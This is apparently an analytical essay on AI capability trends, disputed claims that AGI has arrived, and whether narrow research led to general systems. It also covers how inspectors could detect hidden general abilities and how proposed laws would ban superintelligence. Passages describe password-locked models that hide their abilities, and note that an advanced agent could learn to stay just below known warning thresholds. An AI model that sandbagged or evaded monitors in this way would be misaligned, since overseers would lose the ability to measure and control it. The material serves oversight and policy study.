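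By AI Impacts' method, which measures how far ahead of trend an advance arrives, the jump from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 was small. If horizons double every seven months, going from five hours to 12 is worth about nine months of progress. Opus 4.6 came about three months after Opus 4.5, so it was about six months early. To be ten years early, it would have needed a horizon about 145,000 times as long as Opus 4.5's, or more than 350 years of full-time human work. AI could therefore go from doing tasks that take a person an afternoon to doing tasks that take a career without AI Impacts counting the jump as even a moderate discontinuity. For this reason, the rarity of such discontinuities in history should do little to reassure people who are worried about a trend this steep.

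The figures for individual models are very uncertain. Cotra gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. METR (2026) explains in a March note on its modelling assumptions that about 230 tasks had to cover lengths from one second to more than 20 hours, and that none took longer than 30 hours. The human times for tasks of eight hours or more were often guesses, and METR (2026) reported in January that it had timed people on only five of those 31 tasks. When it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

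The growth rate is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the results in several ways to allow for errors in the human times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The data might therefore not show whether a new model is exactly on the trend or twice as good as the trend predicts.

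The time a task takes people may also be an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) analysed how 26 AI systems did on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time. Going from three-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. A small improvement in ability could have let a model complete tasks across the easy range, which would have looked like a sudden jump. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth itself.

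METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, added much longer tasks and some that require judgement, according to Newsroom America. In one task, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Schaeffer and colleagues criticised this kind of strict marking. The count of useful designs would be zero whether the models were far from producing a useful one or close to it, so it gives little warning of when the first will appear.

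Progress on everyday work may be slower as well as messier. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations of METR's results with data from inside AI companies. At a success rate of 80%, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured on its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's measured horizons also grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted. METR says its tasks are cleaner than most real work. Neither set of data shows a jump, but the two would lead to very different guesses about when AI could do a job that lasts months.

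### When gradual progress has sudden effects

Even if the horizon grows smoothly, success at a particular task can change quickly. Suppose that mistakes are equally likely at every moment of a task and that horizons double every four months. A system with a two-hour horizon completes an eight-hour task about 6% of the time. A year later, its horizon is 16 hours and it succeeds about 71% of the time, so an employer with eight-hour tasks would see AI go from usually failing to usually succeeding within a year.

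Contests magnify small differences even more, because only the order of the competitors matters. Suppose a chess program wins 45% of its games against a champion and loses the rest. It has about a 13% chance of winning a 100-game match. If it improves until it wins 55% of games, that chance rises to about 82%. The improvement is about 70 points on the Elo rating scale, which would take about 17 months for a program gaining 50 points a year. Real chess programs went from losing to grandmasters to beating the world champion, yet the ratings that AI Impacts studied contained no single jump equal to more than ten years of progress.

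Forecasting offers a recent contest between AI and people. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compares a team of its ten best bots with a team of ten professionals on the same questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the professionals' average lead in points per question:

| Season | Professionals' lead |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | 11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | 8.9 |
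| January–March 2025 | 17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | 20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 |

Anyone extending this trend in mid-2025 would have concluded that the bots were falling behind. By summer 2026 the professionals' lead was so small that chance could easily explain it. The bots may have improved steadily while the questions and the professionals varied, or they may have improved abruptly. Wilson gives no scores for the seasons in between, so the table doesn't show which happened. People still have some advantage. Four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot, and a team of all 274 bots trailed by about 12 points.

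Thresholds work in a similar way when people decide whether to use a tool. Suppose a task takes someone an hour, and checking an agent's attempt takes 20 minutes. If the agent fails, the person has to do the task anyway. When the agent succeeds with probability $p$, the expected time in minutes is

$$20+60(1-p)$$

This is less than an hour only if $p$ is above one third. At 30%, the agent wastes two minutes per task on average, so a sensible person won't use it. At 40%, it saves four minutes. OpenAI's agents passed that threshold on delegated tasks of two to four hours between March and October 2026. Use could go from nobody to everybody at the threshold, but the time saved starts at zero and grows gradually. A sudden rise in use is therefore poor evidence of a sudden rise in ability.

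AI Impacts discusses a related argument that uneven skills could cause a jump. A driverless car has to be good enough at everything before it can replace a driver, and by then it may be far better than people at noticing bicycles. Bicycle safety would then improve suddenly when such cars became common. AI Impacts replies that one kind of system often replaces another without a large jump, partly because people can first use the new technology alongside the old. A car that watches for bicycles while a person drives would spread the gain over many years. Christiano similarly expects slightly worse versions to come first.

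The thresholds at which agents become worthwhile tend to average out across an economy if they are scattered. Checking an agent's work is quick in some jobs and slow in others, and some employers can tolerate errors that would ruin another firm. Agents would become worthwhile in a few kinds of work each month, and total output would rise more like Tomasik's sum. But the thresholds could bunch together if many jobs require the same missing ability. If agents could already do most of the steps in a thousand jobs but couldn't remember what they learned on the job from one month to the next, a modest improvement in memory could make them useful in hundreds of those jobs at once, even if memory tests showed nothing unusual.

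## Whether today's systems are general, and whether narrow research produced them

In September 2026, two of the AI industry's most prominent executives said that AI had reached AGI, or probably had. If they are right, how AGI comes about is now partly a historical question. But neither said what they meant by AGI, and whether they are right depends on the definition.

### What OpenAI and Nvidia claimed

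OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, told journalists he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes him calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept". According to *OpenAI总裁：Astra是首个“在10万块GPU上训练的模型”* (卜), a Chinese report on an interview recorded before the launch, Brockman said that the model to cross most people's threshold might be the one before Astra, Astra itself or the next one.

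jasmi.news reports that OpenAI's contract with Microsoft defined AGI as systems capable of earning $100 billion in profits. Brockman told the journalists that AGI no longer triggers anything in a contract, so OpenAI can now use the word more freely.

Three days after the launch, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". Roytburg's *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (2026) notes that Huang credited Astra, which OpenAI had trained on 100,000 Nvidia chips. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that OpenAI's own chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns on the same day.

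Huang had already said in March that AGI was here, months before Astra came out. He was responding to the podcaster Lex Fridman, who had asked about an unusual definition, an AI that could start a technology company and grow it to a value of $1 billion (Fortune, 2026). Huang thought AI could already do that, and added that Fridman hadn't said the company must stay that valuable. A single popular app might be enough to meet this definition, so meeting it is weak evidence of generality. In September Huang gave no definition.

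The AGI Society, which runs the AGI conferences, therefore compared Astra with tests that researchers had proposed. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) lists Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass as human in conversation, and Nilsson's employment test. It also lists the coffee test, in which a robot has to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. No test is generally accepted, and some had not been tried on Astra. For the imitation game, the society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models. The society also warns against crediting one system with what several have done. For example, a stronger internal model found the Navier–Stokes proof, and Astra helped to formalise and check it.

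### High and low scores from one model

On ARC-AGI-3, the set of unfamiliar games from Chollet's foundation, Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the software that connected it to the games. In the standard set-up, it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. In the other, it also kept its hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condensed its history when it grew too long. The set-up mattered more than how much the model reasoned. ARC Prize found that, at a low reasoning setting, Astra scored 17.5% with the standard set-up and 98.0% with the other.

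The second set-up is arguably the fairer comparison with human players, because people remember what they were thinking a moment ago. A person who forgot their thoughts between moves and had only a notepad would also play worse. The standard set-up has the advantage of testing all companies' models the same way, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions.

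Either score is far above the earlier results in ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, which gives 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. But ARC Prize had said in advance that even a perfect score would not prove AGI, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. The benchmark tests only small games, which are a tiny part of that range of skills.

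Astra's results on other tests vary widely. These come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company's launch announcement.

| Test | Astra's score |
|---|---|
| Turning known software flaws into working attacks (ExploitBench) | 100% |
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath Tier 4) | 97.6% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 96.0% |
| Operating a computer (OSWorld 2.0) | 72.6% |
| Work at a command line (Terminal-Bench 4.0) | 57.9% |
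| Professional work (AutomationBench) | 41.4% |
| OpenAI's own data-science tasks | 40.9% |
| Attacks using flaws from the previous three months | 39.0% |
| Genetics (GeneBench Pro) | 37.1% |

Astra scored 100% on an older test of software attacks but 39% on a newer one, and its predecessor's score fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. OpenAI built the newer test because models might have seen the older flaws in their training text. Scores would be expected to drop if some of the models' skill depended on familiar material, but the recent flaws may also be harder to exploit, or the marking stricter.

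Low scores alone don't make Astra narrow. The percentages aren't on a common scale, and OpenAI gives no human scores for comparison. If most geneticists would get 20% on the genetics test, 37% would be very good. People's abilities are uneven too, and a brilliant surgeon who is bad at tax law still counts as generally intelligent. The score for professional work counts more against Astra under the definition in OpenAI's charter, which requires AI to outperform people at most economically valuable work. Astra failed more than half of the professional tasks, though its score was more than double its predecessor's 18.1%.

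### The dispute in *Nature*

*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a *Nature* article published early in 2026, well before Astra, makes the most careful case that AGI already exists. In it, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, a group of philosophers and scientists at the University of California San Diego, start from a common definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can do.

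Johnson, writing for the university, describes the three tiers of evidence that Chen and colleagues use. The lowest is ordinary conversation. In a 2025 study, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. The next is expert performance, such as winning Olympiad gold medals and solving PhD-level problems in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery. Chen and colleagues argue that language models have already reached the first two tiers, and that the third can't be a requirement for general intelligence because hardly any person reaches it.

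They apply the same reasoning to other objections. No individual knows everything, so AGI needn't know everything either. Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthetic speech, so intelligence doesn't require movement. They also deny that slow learning counts against a system, because a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took one.

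Chen and colleagues disagree with Chollet about the chess comparison, where he would call the faster learner more intelligent. They are measuring breadth while he is measuring learning efficiency, and each could accept the other's facts.

Philosophers discussing the article in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* raised other problems. Daniel Story pointed out that the article defines general intelligence by what humans can do, but then accuses critics of bias towards humans for mentioning tasks that need a body. Tim Maudlin objected that behaviour can't establish intelligence, because a big enough look-up table could reply well to any typed message and nobody would call it intelligent.

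Maudlin is right about the principle, but we can learn little from it about real models. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{470}$ different 100-token messages, and the visible universe contains only about $10^{80}$ atoms, so a model that fits in a data centre must be doing something other than looking up whole replies. Maudlin answers that language models are themselves unintelligent systems much smaller than the universe, but whether they are unintelligent is the point in dispute.

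In *AI and the human mind*, a reply published in *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) argues that the known mechanism by which language models generate text is enough to explain what they do, so we don't need to infer intelligence. On this view, establishing AGI would require finding behaviour that the mechanism can't fully explain. Perhaps no machine could meet that standard, since engineers always know how they built it. Knowing that a model predicts tokens also doesn't tell us what it learned in order to predict them, as the Othello experiments showed.

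Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Gary Marcus replied in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that the term AGI originally meant robust, flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, and that high benchmark scores don't demonstrate this. They cite an experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The final ratings often agreed, but where the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to withhold judgement while the models gave confident answers.

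This is better evidence than Maudlin's table because it concerns behaviour, and Chen and colleagues agree that behaviour counts. Better training might fix this sort of fault, though. In the same reply, Quattrociocchi and colleagues wrote that language models struggle with long-horizon reasoning, and played down their mathematical results as rapid searches through existing techniques. Both points have been harder to defend since the proofs of late 2026.

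### Tests that nobody has passed yet

After Huang's post in September, Marcus complained of "no evidence and no definitions" and of "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*. His own standard is the ten tasks in his bet with Brundage. They include following the plot of a new film, learning almost any new video game within hours, writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description, and converting any published proof into a form a computer can check. Three others are writing Pulitzer-worthy books, writing Oscar-worthy screenplays and making Nobel-worthy discoveries.

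*Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* describes a bet between Marcus and Brundage, which Brundage wins if AI can do eight of the ten tasks by then. The loser gives money to charity, $2,000 if it is Marcus and $20,000 if it is Brundage. At those stakes, Brundage needs about a 91% chance of winning to break even on average.

Because the bet allows only two failures, AI has to manage at least one of the three prize-level tasks, and almost nobody can do any of them. A system could therefore match an ordinary person at every cognitive task and still lose the bet for Brundage. A win would be strong evidence of AGI, much stronger than the evidence a loss would provide against it.

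Demis Hassabis has proposed an even harder test. A developer would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Hassabis expects AGI within two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026). By AGI he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. That range would have to include the rarest abilities, which Chen and colleagues put in their optional third tier. A failure on the test would also be hard to interpret, because there is much less text from before 1911 than modern models train on.

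Shane Legg sets a lower bar with "minimal AGI", a system that can do the cognitive things people can typically do. In November he provisionally estimated a 65% chance that it would arrive before 2028, as Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). So Legg, who helped popularise the term "AGI", doesn't think it is here even by this definition.

Others think AGI arrived years ago. In Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google separates generality from level of ability. He argues that the first large language models were already general, although barely articulate, and contrasts them with a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, tells Musser that a truly intelligent system would learn better than people do after reading far less.

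If "general" means breadth at any level of skill, Agüera y Arcas is right that today's systems are general. If it means doing most computer-based work as dependably as a competent employee, Astra's scores are evidence against Astra being general. If it means learning efficiently, Astra has passed one demanding test in an artificial setting. Astra is at least general enough that its origins are relevant to whether narrow research can lead to AGI.

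### Where the parts came from

Much of the technology behind Astra began in research with modest aims. Nvidia was founded in 1993 to make graphics chips for computer games. To draw a scene, a computer does similar arithmetic for each of a million or more pixels, so the company designed chips that do many simple calculations at once. Training a neural network also consists largely of simple calculations that a chip can do in parallel. Sales to gamers had paid for much of the chips' development by 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained the vision network AlexNet on two gaming cards in five or six days.

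Word prediction became a practical tool in speech recognition. In the 1970s Frederick Jelinek's group at IBM wanted a computer to take dictation, and many phrases sound almost alike. They chose the most probable words using

$$P(\text{words}\mid\text{sound})\propto P(\text{sound}\mid\text{words})\times P(\text{words})$$

The first factor on the right is how well the words fit the sound. The second is how likely anyone is to say those words, and a program that estimates this likelihood is called a language model. Suppose a recording fits "wreck a nice beach" three times as well as "recognise speech", but people say "recognise speech" 60 times as often. The computer should choose "recognise speech", which is 20 times as probable overall. Jelinek's group also devised perplexity, a measure of language models that researchers still use. It equals $2^L$, where $L$ is the average loss in bits, so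 a loss of three bits gives a perplexity of eight, the same uncertainty as a choice among eight equally likely words.

The network design came from research on machine translation. Earlier translation networks processed a sentence one word at a time. In *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), Ashish Vaswani and colleagues, mostly at Google, introduced the transformer, which compares all the words in a sentence with each other at once. This suited graphics chips very well. Their large version trained for three and a half days on eight chips and set a new record for translating English into German. The usual way of cutting text into tokens also came from translation researchers, who adapted a data-compression method to cope with rare words.

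On this reading of the history, narrow research did lead most of the way. The money for the parts came from gaming, dictation software and translation services, and hardly anyone involved needed to have AGI in mind. But the list is a little selective, because neural networks owe a lot to people who wanted to understand the mind, including Hinton and the psychologist David Rumelhart, who helped popularise the usual training method in 1986.

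### The laboratories that put them together

The contrary reading is that someone has to set out to combine narrow advances into a general system. Hassabis, Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010 to build general intelligence, and OpenAI's founders had the same ambition in 2015. When Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI said the money would help it build AGI. GPT-3, far larger than GPT-2, followed within a year.

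The AGI laboratories also contributed their own methods. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by having people repeatedly pick the better of two short clips. They wanted a way to give AI systems goals that are hard to write down. Developers later used the method to turn text predictors into helpful assistants.

These laboratories mainly added scale. Astra's training used more than 100,000 chips, at least 12,500 times as many as the first transformer's, and each chip was far faster. Brockman said in an interview that OpenAI wants to build one AGI and one system, not separate products for consumers and businesses. A translation company would have had little reason to spend so much on training. By 2019, Google, where the transformer originated, was using a descendant of it to improve search results.

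The two readings rest on nearly the same facts but give them different weight. If the parts matter most, researchers with narrow goals can do most of the work toward AGI without aiming for it. If assembly matters most, narrow research only supplies the parts, and somebody still has to decide to build AGI. The history so far fits a mix of the two, since most of the parts were developed without AGI as the goal but were assembled deliberately. It includes no example of AGI arising without anyone intending it.

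Both readings leave open whether the route was gradual. Parts accumulated over about fifty years, which looks gradual, but a laboratory that wants AGI will pay for a much bigger step than the next product requires. ARC Prize described Astra as a "step-function change". The readings differ more over how visible the route is. Jelinek's group published its work, yet nobody looking at a dictation program in 1977 could have seen where it would lead. OpenAI states its goal but keeps its strongest models and most of its methods private.

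### What evidence would decide between the readings

OpenAI's and Microsoft's budget records from 2019 and 2020 would help historians judge whether GPT-3 could have been developed for commercial reasons alone. It might have been if the companies justified its cost by expected sales of writing tools. If they justified it mainly by the prospect of AGI, the goal of building AGI was more likely necessary.

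It would also help to know how close other companies were. *Large Language Models in Machine Translation*, a 2007 paper by Thorsten Brants and colleagues at Google, describes models trained on up to two trillion tokens of text. That is more than six times what GPT-3 trained on, and the aim was only better translation. But the models only counted sequences of up to five words, so the extra text didn't make them general. In 2017 researchers at the Chinese search company Baidu found that errors in translation, speech recognition and two other fields fell predictably as networks trained on more data. Companies with narrow products therefore had a reason to scale up and evidence that doing so would reduce errors.

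If OpenAI had not built GPT-3, the growth in model sizes suggests that someone else would have built a model as large only about eight months later. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters in February 2019. A year later Microsoft announced a model with 17 billion, which it wanted for jobs such as summarising documents. At that rate of growth, someone would have reached GPT-3's 175 billion in about January 2021.

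The estimate is probably too short, because laboratories that wanted AGI helped create the trend. It starts with OpenAI's GPT-2, and Microsoft had already invested in OpenAI when it built the larger model. Better evidence would be a company with no interest in AGI building a broad language model without GPT-2 to imitate. No company did so before GPT-3, and afterwards every developer knew what scaling could do. Narrow commercial research would quite likely have produced something like GPT-3 within a few years. It is much less clear that anyone would have gone on to train a model on 100,000 chips without expecting it to lead to AGI.

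## Whether anyone could tell a general system from a narrow one

OpenAI and its rivals test their models for general ability because they are trying to produce it, but a company that buys a system for one job has no such reason to test for it. Quay, the imaginary system that stacks containers at a port, could be broader or less safe than its owners think because they test it only on port work, because training has produced a planner inside it, or because it has so far been too weak to do harm. An inspector would have to look for abilities that nobody had asked Quay to use.

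### What an inspector could check

The easiest evidence to get is how the developers made the system. Quay's supplier can say in one e-mail whether it runs on a language model trained on the web or learned only from port records. It almost certainly has broad knowledge if it runs on such a model, but broad ability is unlikely if it learned only from port records.

The inspector could also test Quay on other work. Quay accepts only lists of ships, containers and cranes, so the inspector would have to describe a hospital as if it were a port, with patients as containers and operating theatres as cranes. A good plan would show that Quay's skill isn't limited to ports. But the skill might still be limited to scheduling, because changing the labels leaves the mathematical problem much the same.

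The inspector could learn more by training a copy of Quay on 50 worked examples from each of several unrelated subjects, and training a new network of the same design on the same examples. If Quay improved much faster, it either already had some ability in those subjects or learns efficiently. Both would be signs of generality, which can mean either broad ability or efficient learning.

Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues tried something similar in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024). They trained language models to perform like weaker ones unless the prompt contained a password. Training on a few good worked examples often restored the full ability without the password. That is encouraging, but the researchers knew which ability they had hidden, while Quay's inspector would have to guess.

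### Abilities that people found late

Users and researchers have repeatedly found that a released model could do more than its early test scores suggested. In the best-known case, described in the 2022 paper *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Takeshi Kojima and colleagues gave a version of GPT-3 multi-step arithmetic word problems. It answered 17.7% correctly, but 78.7% when they added "Let's think step by step" before the answer. On a harder set of school problems, the score rose from 10.4% to 40.7%.

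The phrase made the model write out intermediate results, which became part of the text it was processing, so each later step could build on them. The model's parameters didn't change. Accuracy depended heavily on the wording. "Let's think" on its own gave 57.5%, and "Abrakadabra!" gave 15.5%. Anyone who had tested the model only with ordinary prompts would have concluded that it was bad at such problems.

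OpenAI released gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct in September 2023, and within days users found that it played chess well if the prompt looked like the written record of a game. The computer scientist Mathieu Acher estimated its rating at about 1,750, the level of a decent club player. OpenAI's chat models, which most people used, played much worse and often made illegal moves.

Such discoveries can improve a model as much as making it far larger would. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Tom Davidson and colleagues surveyed techniques that improve a model after its main training, such as better prompts, tools and fine-tuning. Most raised benchmark scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. A model's scores at release are therefore closer to a minimum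 than to a full measure of its abilities.

### Why a failed test proves little

If a model solves a problem that it can't have seen before or guessed, it has the ability being tested. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have used the wrong prompt, allowed too little time, left out a necessary tool or misread its answer format.

Even a long run of failures leaves room for a useful ability. Suppose a system succeeds on 3% of its attempts at a task. The chance that it fails 100 times in a row is

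$$(1-0.03)^{100}\approx0.05$$

so a tester who sees 100 failures can't confidently rule out a success rate of 3%. That rate would be useless to a surgeon. But someone who can check answers automatically could run a thousand attempts and expect about 30 correct ones.

More attempts with the same prompt would narrow that range but not solve the larger problem. If Kojima and colleagues had asked only for immediate answers, a million attempts would have let them measure the 17.7% score very precisely, but they would not have found the 78.7% score without changing the prompt.

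Negative results are still evidence that a model lacks an ability. If skilled testers spend months on a model, using fine-tuning and every tool they can think of, and never get it to design a working enzyme, it probably can't. That conclusion depends on how hard they tried, so a useful report would include their methods and the hours they spent. The tests also cover only enzyme design. Nobody could test a model this thoroughly on every task a person can do, and a company that thinks its model only plans port operations is unlikely to make that effort for any of them.

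### Signs that a network has become general

A single model at least has an owner who can run tests on it, whereas a patchwork AGI, whose general ability belongs to a network of agents, might have hundreds of owners. Tomašev and colleagues suggest three signs that such a network has become general, each of which requires different data.

| Sign | Data an observer would need | What could cause a false alarm |
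|---|---|---|
| The network routinely completes tasks that no member can do alone, in many fields | Results on the same tasks for the network and for each agent by itself | Poor prompts or missing tools in the tests of single agents |
| New collaborations keep producing new kinds of ability | Dated records of which agents worked together, on what and with what result | An upgrade to one agent's underlying model |
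| Some agents form a stable cluster that exchanges a great deal of information | The volume and timing of messages between agents, and identities that last | An ordinary busy service, such as payments |

Confirming that no agent in a group can do a task alone means proving a negative for each agent. No one could test every possible group in advance either. Ten agents can form 1,013 groups of two or more, and thirty can form more than a billion, so observers would have to watch the groups that actually form.

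Dense communication is easier to measure but is weaker evidence of ability. The agents that turned a software cache into a message board in July 2026 would have looked like a cluster of this kind, although many of their messages were based on false beliefs. The evidence would be stronger if the cluster's results also improved suddenly.

Agents are also hard to count, because people and programs can delete them, copy them or have them create more agents. Tomašev and colleagues propose giving each agent an unforgeable identity tied to a legal owner, and recording its actions in a tamper-proof log. They would keep some warning thresholds secret, since an advanced agent could learn to stay just below a known one. Because there may be no clear moment when a patchwork becomes general, they would track how fast its abilities grow as well as whether those abilities have crossed a threshold.

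They propose all this for controlled markets, separated from the open internet, where someone can require agents to register. Outside such markets, competing companies would each hold some of the records and have good commercial reasons not to share them. An observer would see only a few owners' logs and perhaps the finished work.

### Where European law draws the line

The European Union's AI Act puts special duties on providers of "general-purpose AI models", so it already needs a working definition of generality. It defines them as models that display "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market".

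The European Commission made this more concrete in its guidelines of July 2025. It considers a model general-purpose if its training used more than $10^{23}$ floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language, as text or audio, or turn text into images or video. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the guidelines with an earlier working paper, notes that the working paper's threshold was ten times lower.

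A common estimate of a language model's training compute is

$$C\approx6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens in training. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, comes to about $3\times10^{23}$ FLOP, three times the threshold. Every leading language model since then is far above it.

The threshold is only indicative. The law firm Freshfields explains that a model can meet the threshold and still fall outside the definition if it handles only a narrow task, such as transcribing speech or sharpening images. Technology's Legal Edge, a legal blog, adds the example of weather modelling. A smaller model can also count as general-purpose if it is broad enough. The guidelines don't define "significant generality", so borderline cases depend on judgement.

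A narrow label wouldn't by itself exempt a system from the rule. If Quay is a general language model with an interface for port planners, the underlying model is still covered, and its supplier has the duties. The port company usually wouldn't take on those duties by fine-tuning the model, because under the guidelines a company that modifies a model becomes a provider only if it uses more than about a third of the original training compute.

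The rule would be more likely to miss a general system that didn't resemble a language model. A version of Quay that produced only crane movements would fail the output test, however capable its internal planner was. The algorithm that Steven Byrnes expects, which might learn to human level on one gaming graphics card, would fail the compute test. Such a card does very roughly $10^{14}$ operations a second, so it would take about 32 years to reach $10^{23}$. Either system could still count as general-purpose if someone showed that it was. But the developer makes the first assessment and has little reason to look further if it thinks the product is narrow.

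The duties also apply to each model separately, and there is no category for a network of agents that is general only as a whole. Most agents run on large language models that the rule already covers, so this gap matters mainly for systems made of truly narrow parts. The Act allowed the Commission to fine providers of general-purpose models from August 2026. Orrick expects the guidelines to keep changing as the technology does.

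### Proposals to forbid AGI and allow narrow AI

European law lets companies build general models if they meet certain requirements. Some politicians and campaigners want to ban the most capable ones. Their bills target superintelligence, usually understood as AI that surpasses people in nearly every field, but the definitions can also cover AGI.

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the broadest of these bills in the United States. Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence to include any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Many researchers define AGI as a system that matches people across a broad range of tasks. The bill's definition also covers any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment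 of humanity.

The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules, and it would ban any system with even one "precursor" trait. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these traits include the capacity to deceive people, to modify the system's own functions, to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to automate or greatly accelerate AI research.

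The campaign group ControlAI drafted a British counterpart, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in September. The draft defines superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage national security because it can neutralise or get around the government, the armed forces, the intelligence services or the police. It doesn't mention human-level performance, and it would ban even a narrow system with that power while allowing a general system without it.

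ControlAI would also restrict improvements in four skills: hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing weapons or other dangerous technology. Developers would have to manage other abilities that could bring "transferable gains" in those four. This requirement would be hard to apply because nobody can yet predict reliably which skills will carry over.

In *Engineering the future*, part of the 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes forbidding systems that are highly autonomous, highly general and highly capable all at once. AlphaGo would be acceptable because it is capable but narrow, and a small language model because it is general but neither autonomous nor very capable. Systems with two of the properties would need great care. Aguirre calls what remains "Tool AI" and thinks it could provide almost everything people want from AGI.

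The proposals would affect the routes to AGI differently:

| Route | Sanders and Casar | ControlAI | Aguirre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised systems combine | Unclear if no single system matches people | Stops it if the combination is one system that could overpower the authorities | Allows it under strict human control |
| One training task produces broad ability | Stops it once the model matches people or shows a listed trait | Restricts it when a listed skill improves | Stops it before all three properties are high |
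| Tools automate AI research | Stops it, even if the tools are narrow | Stops it unless people approve each stage | Allows tools that people direct, within limits on compute |
| A small project finds a new method | Stops it only after someone notices | Stops it only after someone notices | Compute limits might never apply |
| A general system passes for a narrow one | Covers it, if someone tests it | Covers recklessness and allows inspections | Requires guarantees about any autonomous system |

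The proposals differ widely on combined systems. Aguirre would accept a composite that was both highly general and highly capable, citing Drexler's AI services as a model, provided that people could follow what the parts were doing and none of the parts was close to AGI. An unplanned patchwork with no one in charge would not meet these conditions. Aguirre therefore favors the first route to AGI rather than forbidding it, and argues that limits on compute would make composites the practical choice even if they are harder to build.

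ControlAI's exception for automated research depends on who makes the decisions. Research would count as automated only if AI systems influenced its aims or methods without a person specifying or approving them before each important stage. A laboratory could therefore keep using agents for narrow research tasks if people approved the plans. Those approvals would limit how much the agents could speed up research, by Amdahl's law, and this is presumably part of their purpose. But tired reviewers might approve whatever the agents proposed, and the step-by-step route to general intelligence would then continue despite the approvals.

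ControlAI's draft would only partly protect research that isn't intended to build AGI. It would make it an offence to act with "reckless disregard" for the risk of developing superintelligence, and courts would presume a substantial risk if the work had materially improved one of the listed skills. A port company with no warning signs would probably be safe from prosecution. If it found something alarming, a self-reporting scheme would protect it, provided it had taken the required precautions. Inspectors with grounds for suspicion could also operate a system themselves, without the owner watching, but failed tests would still prove little.

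The American phrase about easy modification covers abilities that people discover late, because a model could fall under the ban before anyone had found the right prompt. The phrase also makes the law hard to obey. For example, a developer in early 2022 could not have known how much adding five words to a prompt would improve GPT-3's arithmetic.

### Bans that reach too far or not far enough

Critics object that a line drawn early enough to work would forbid systems already in use. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the sponsors' press release describes current models as able to hack computers and automate research towards smarter AI. The bill lists both traits, so by the sponsors' description it would outlaw models that companies already sell. It might also outlaw a narrow chip-design tool that sped up AI research enough.

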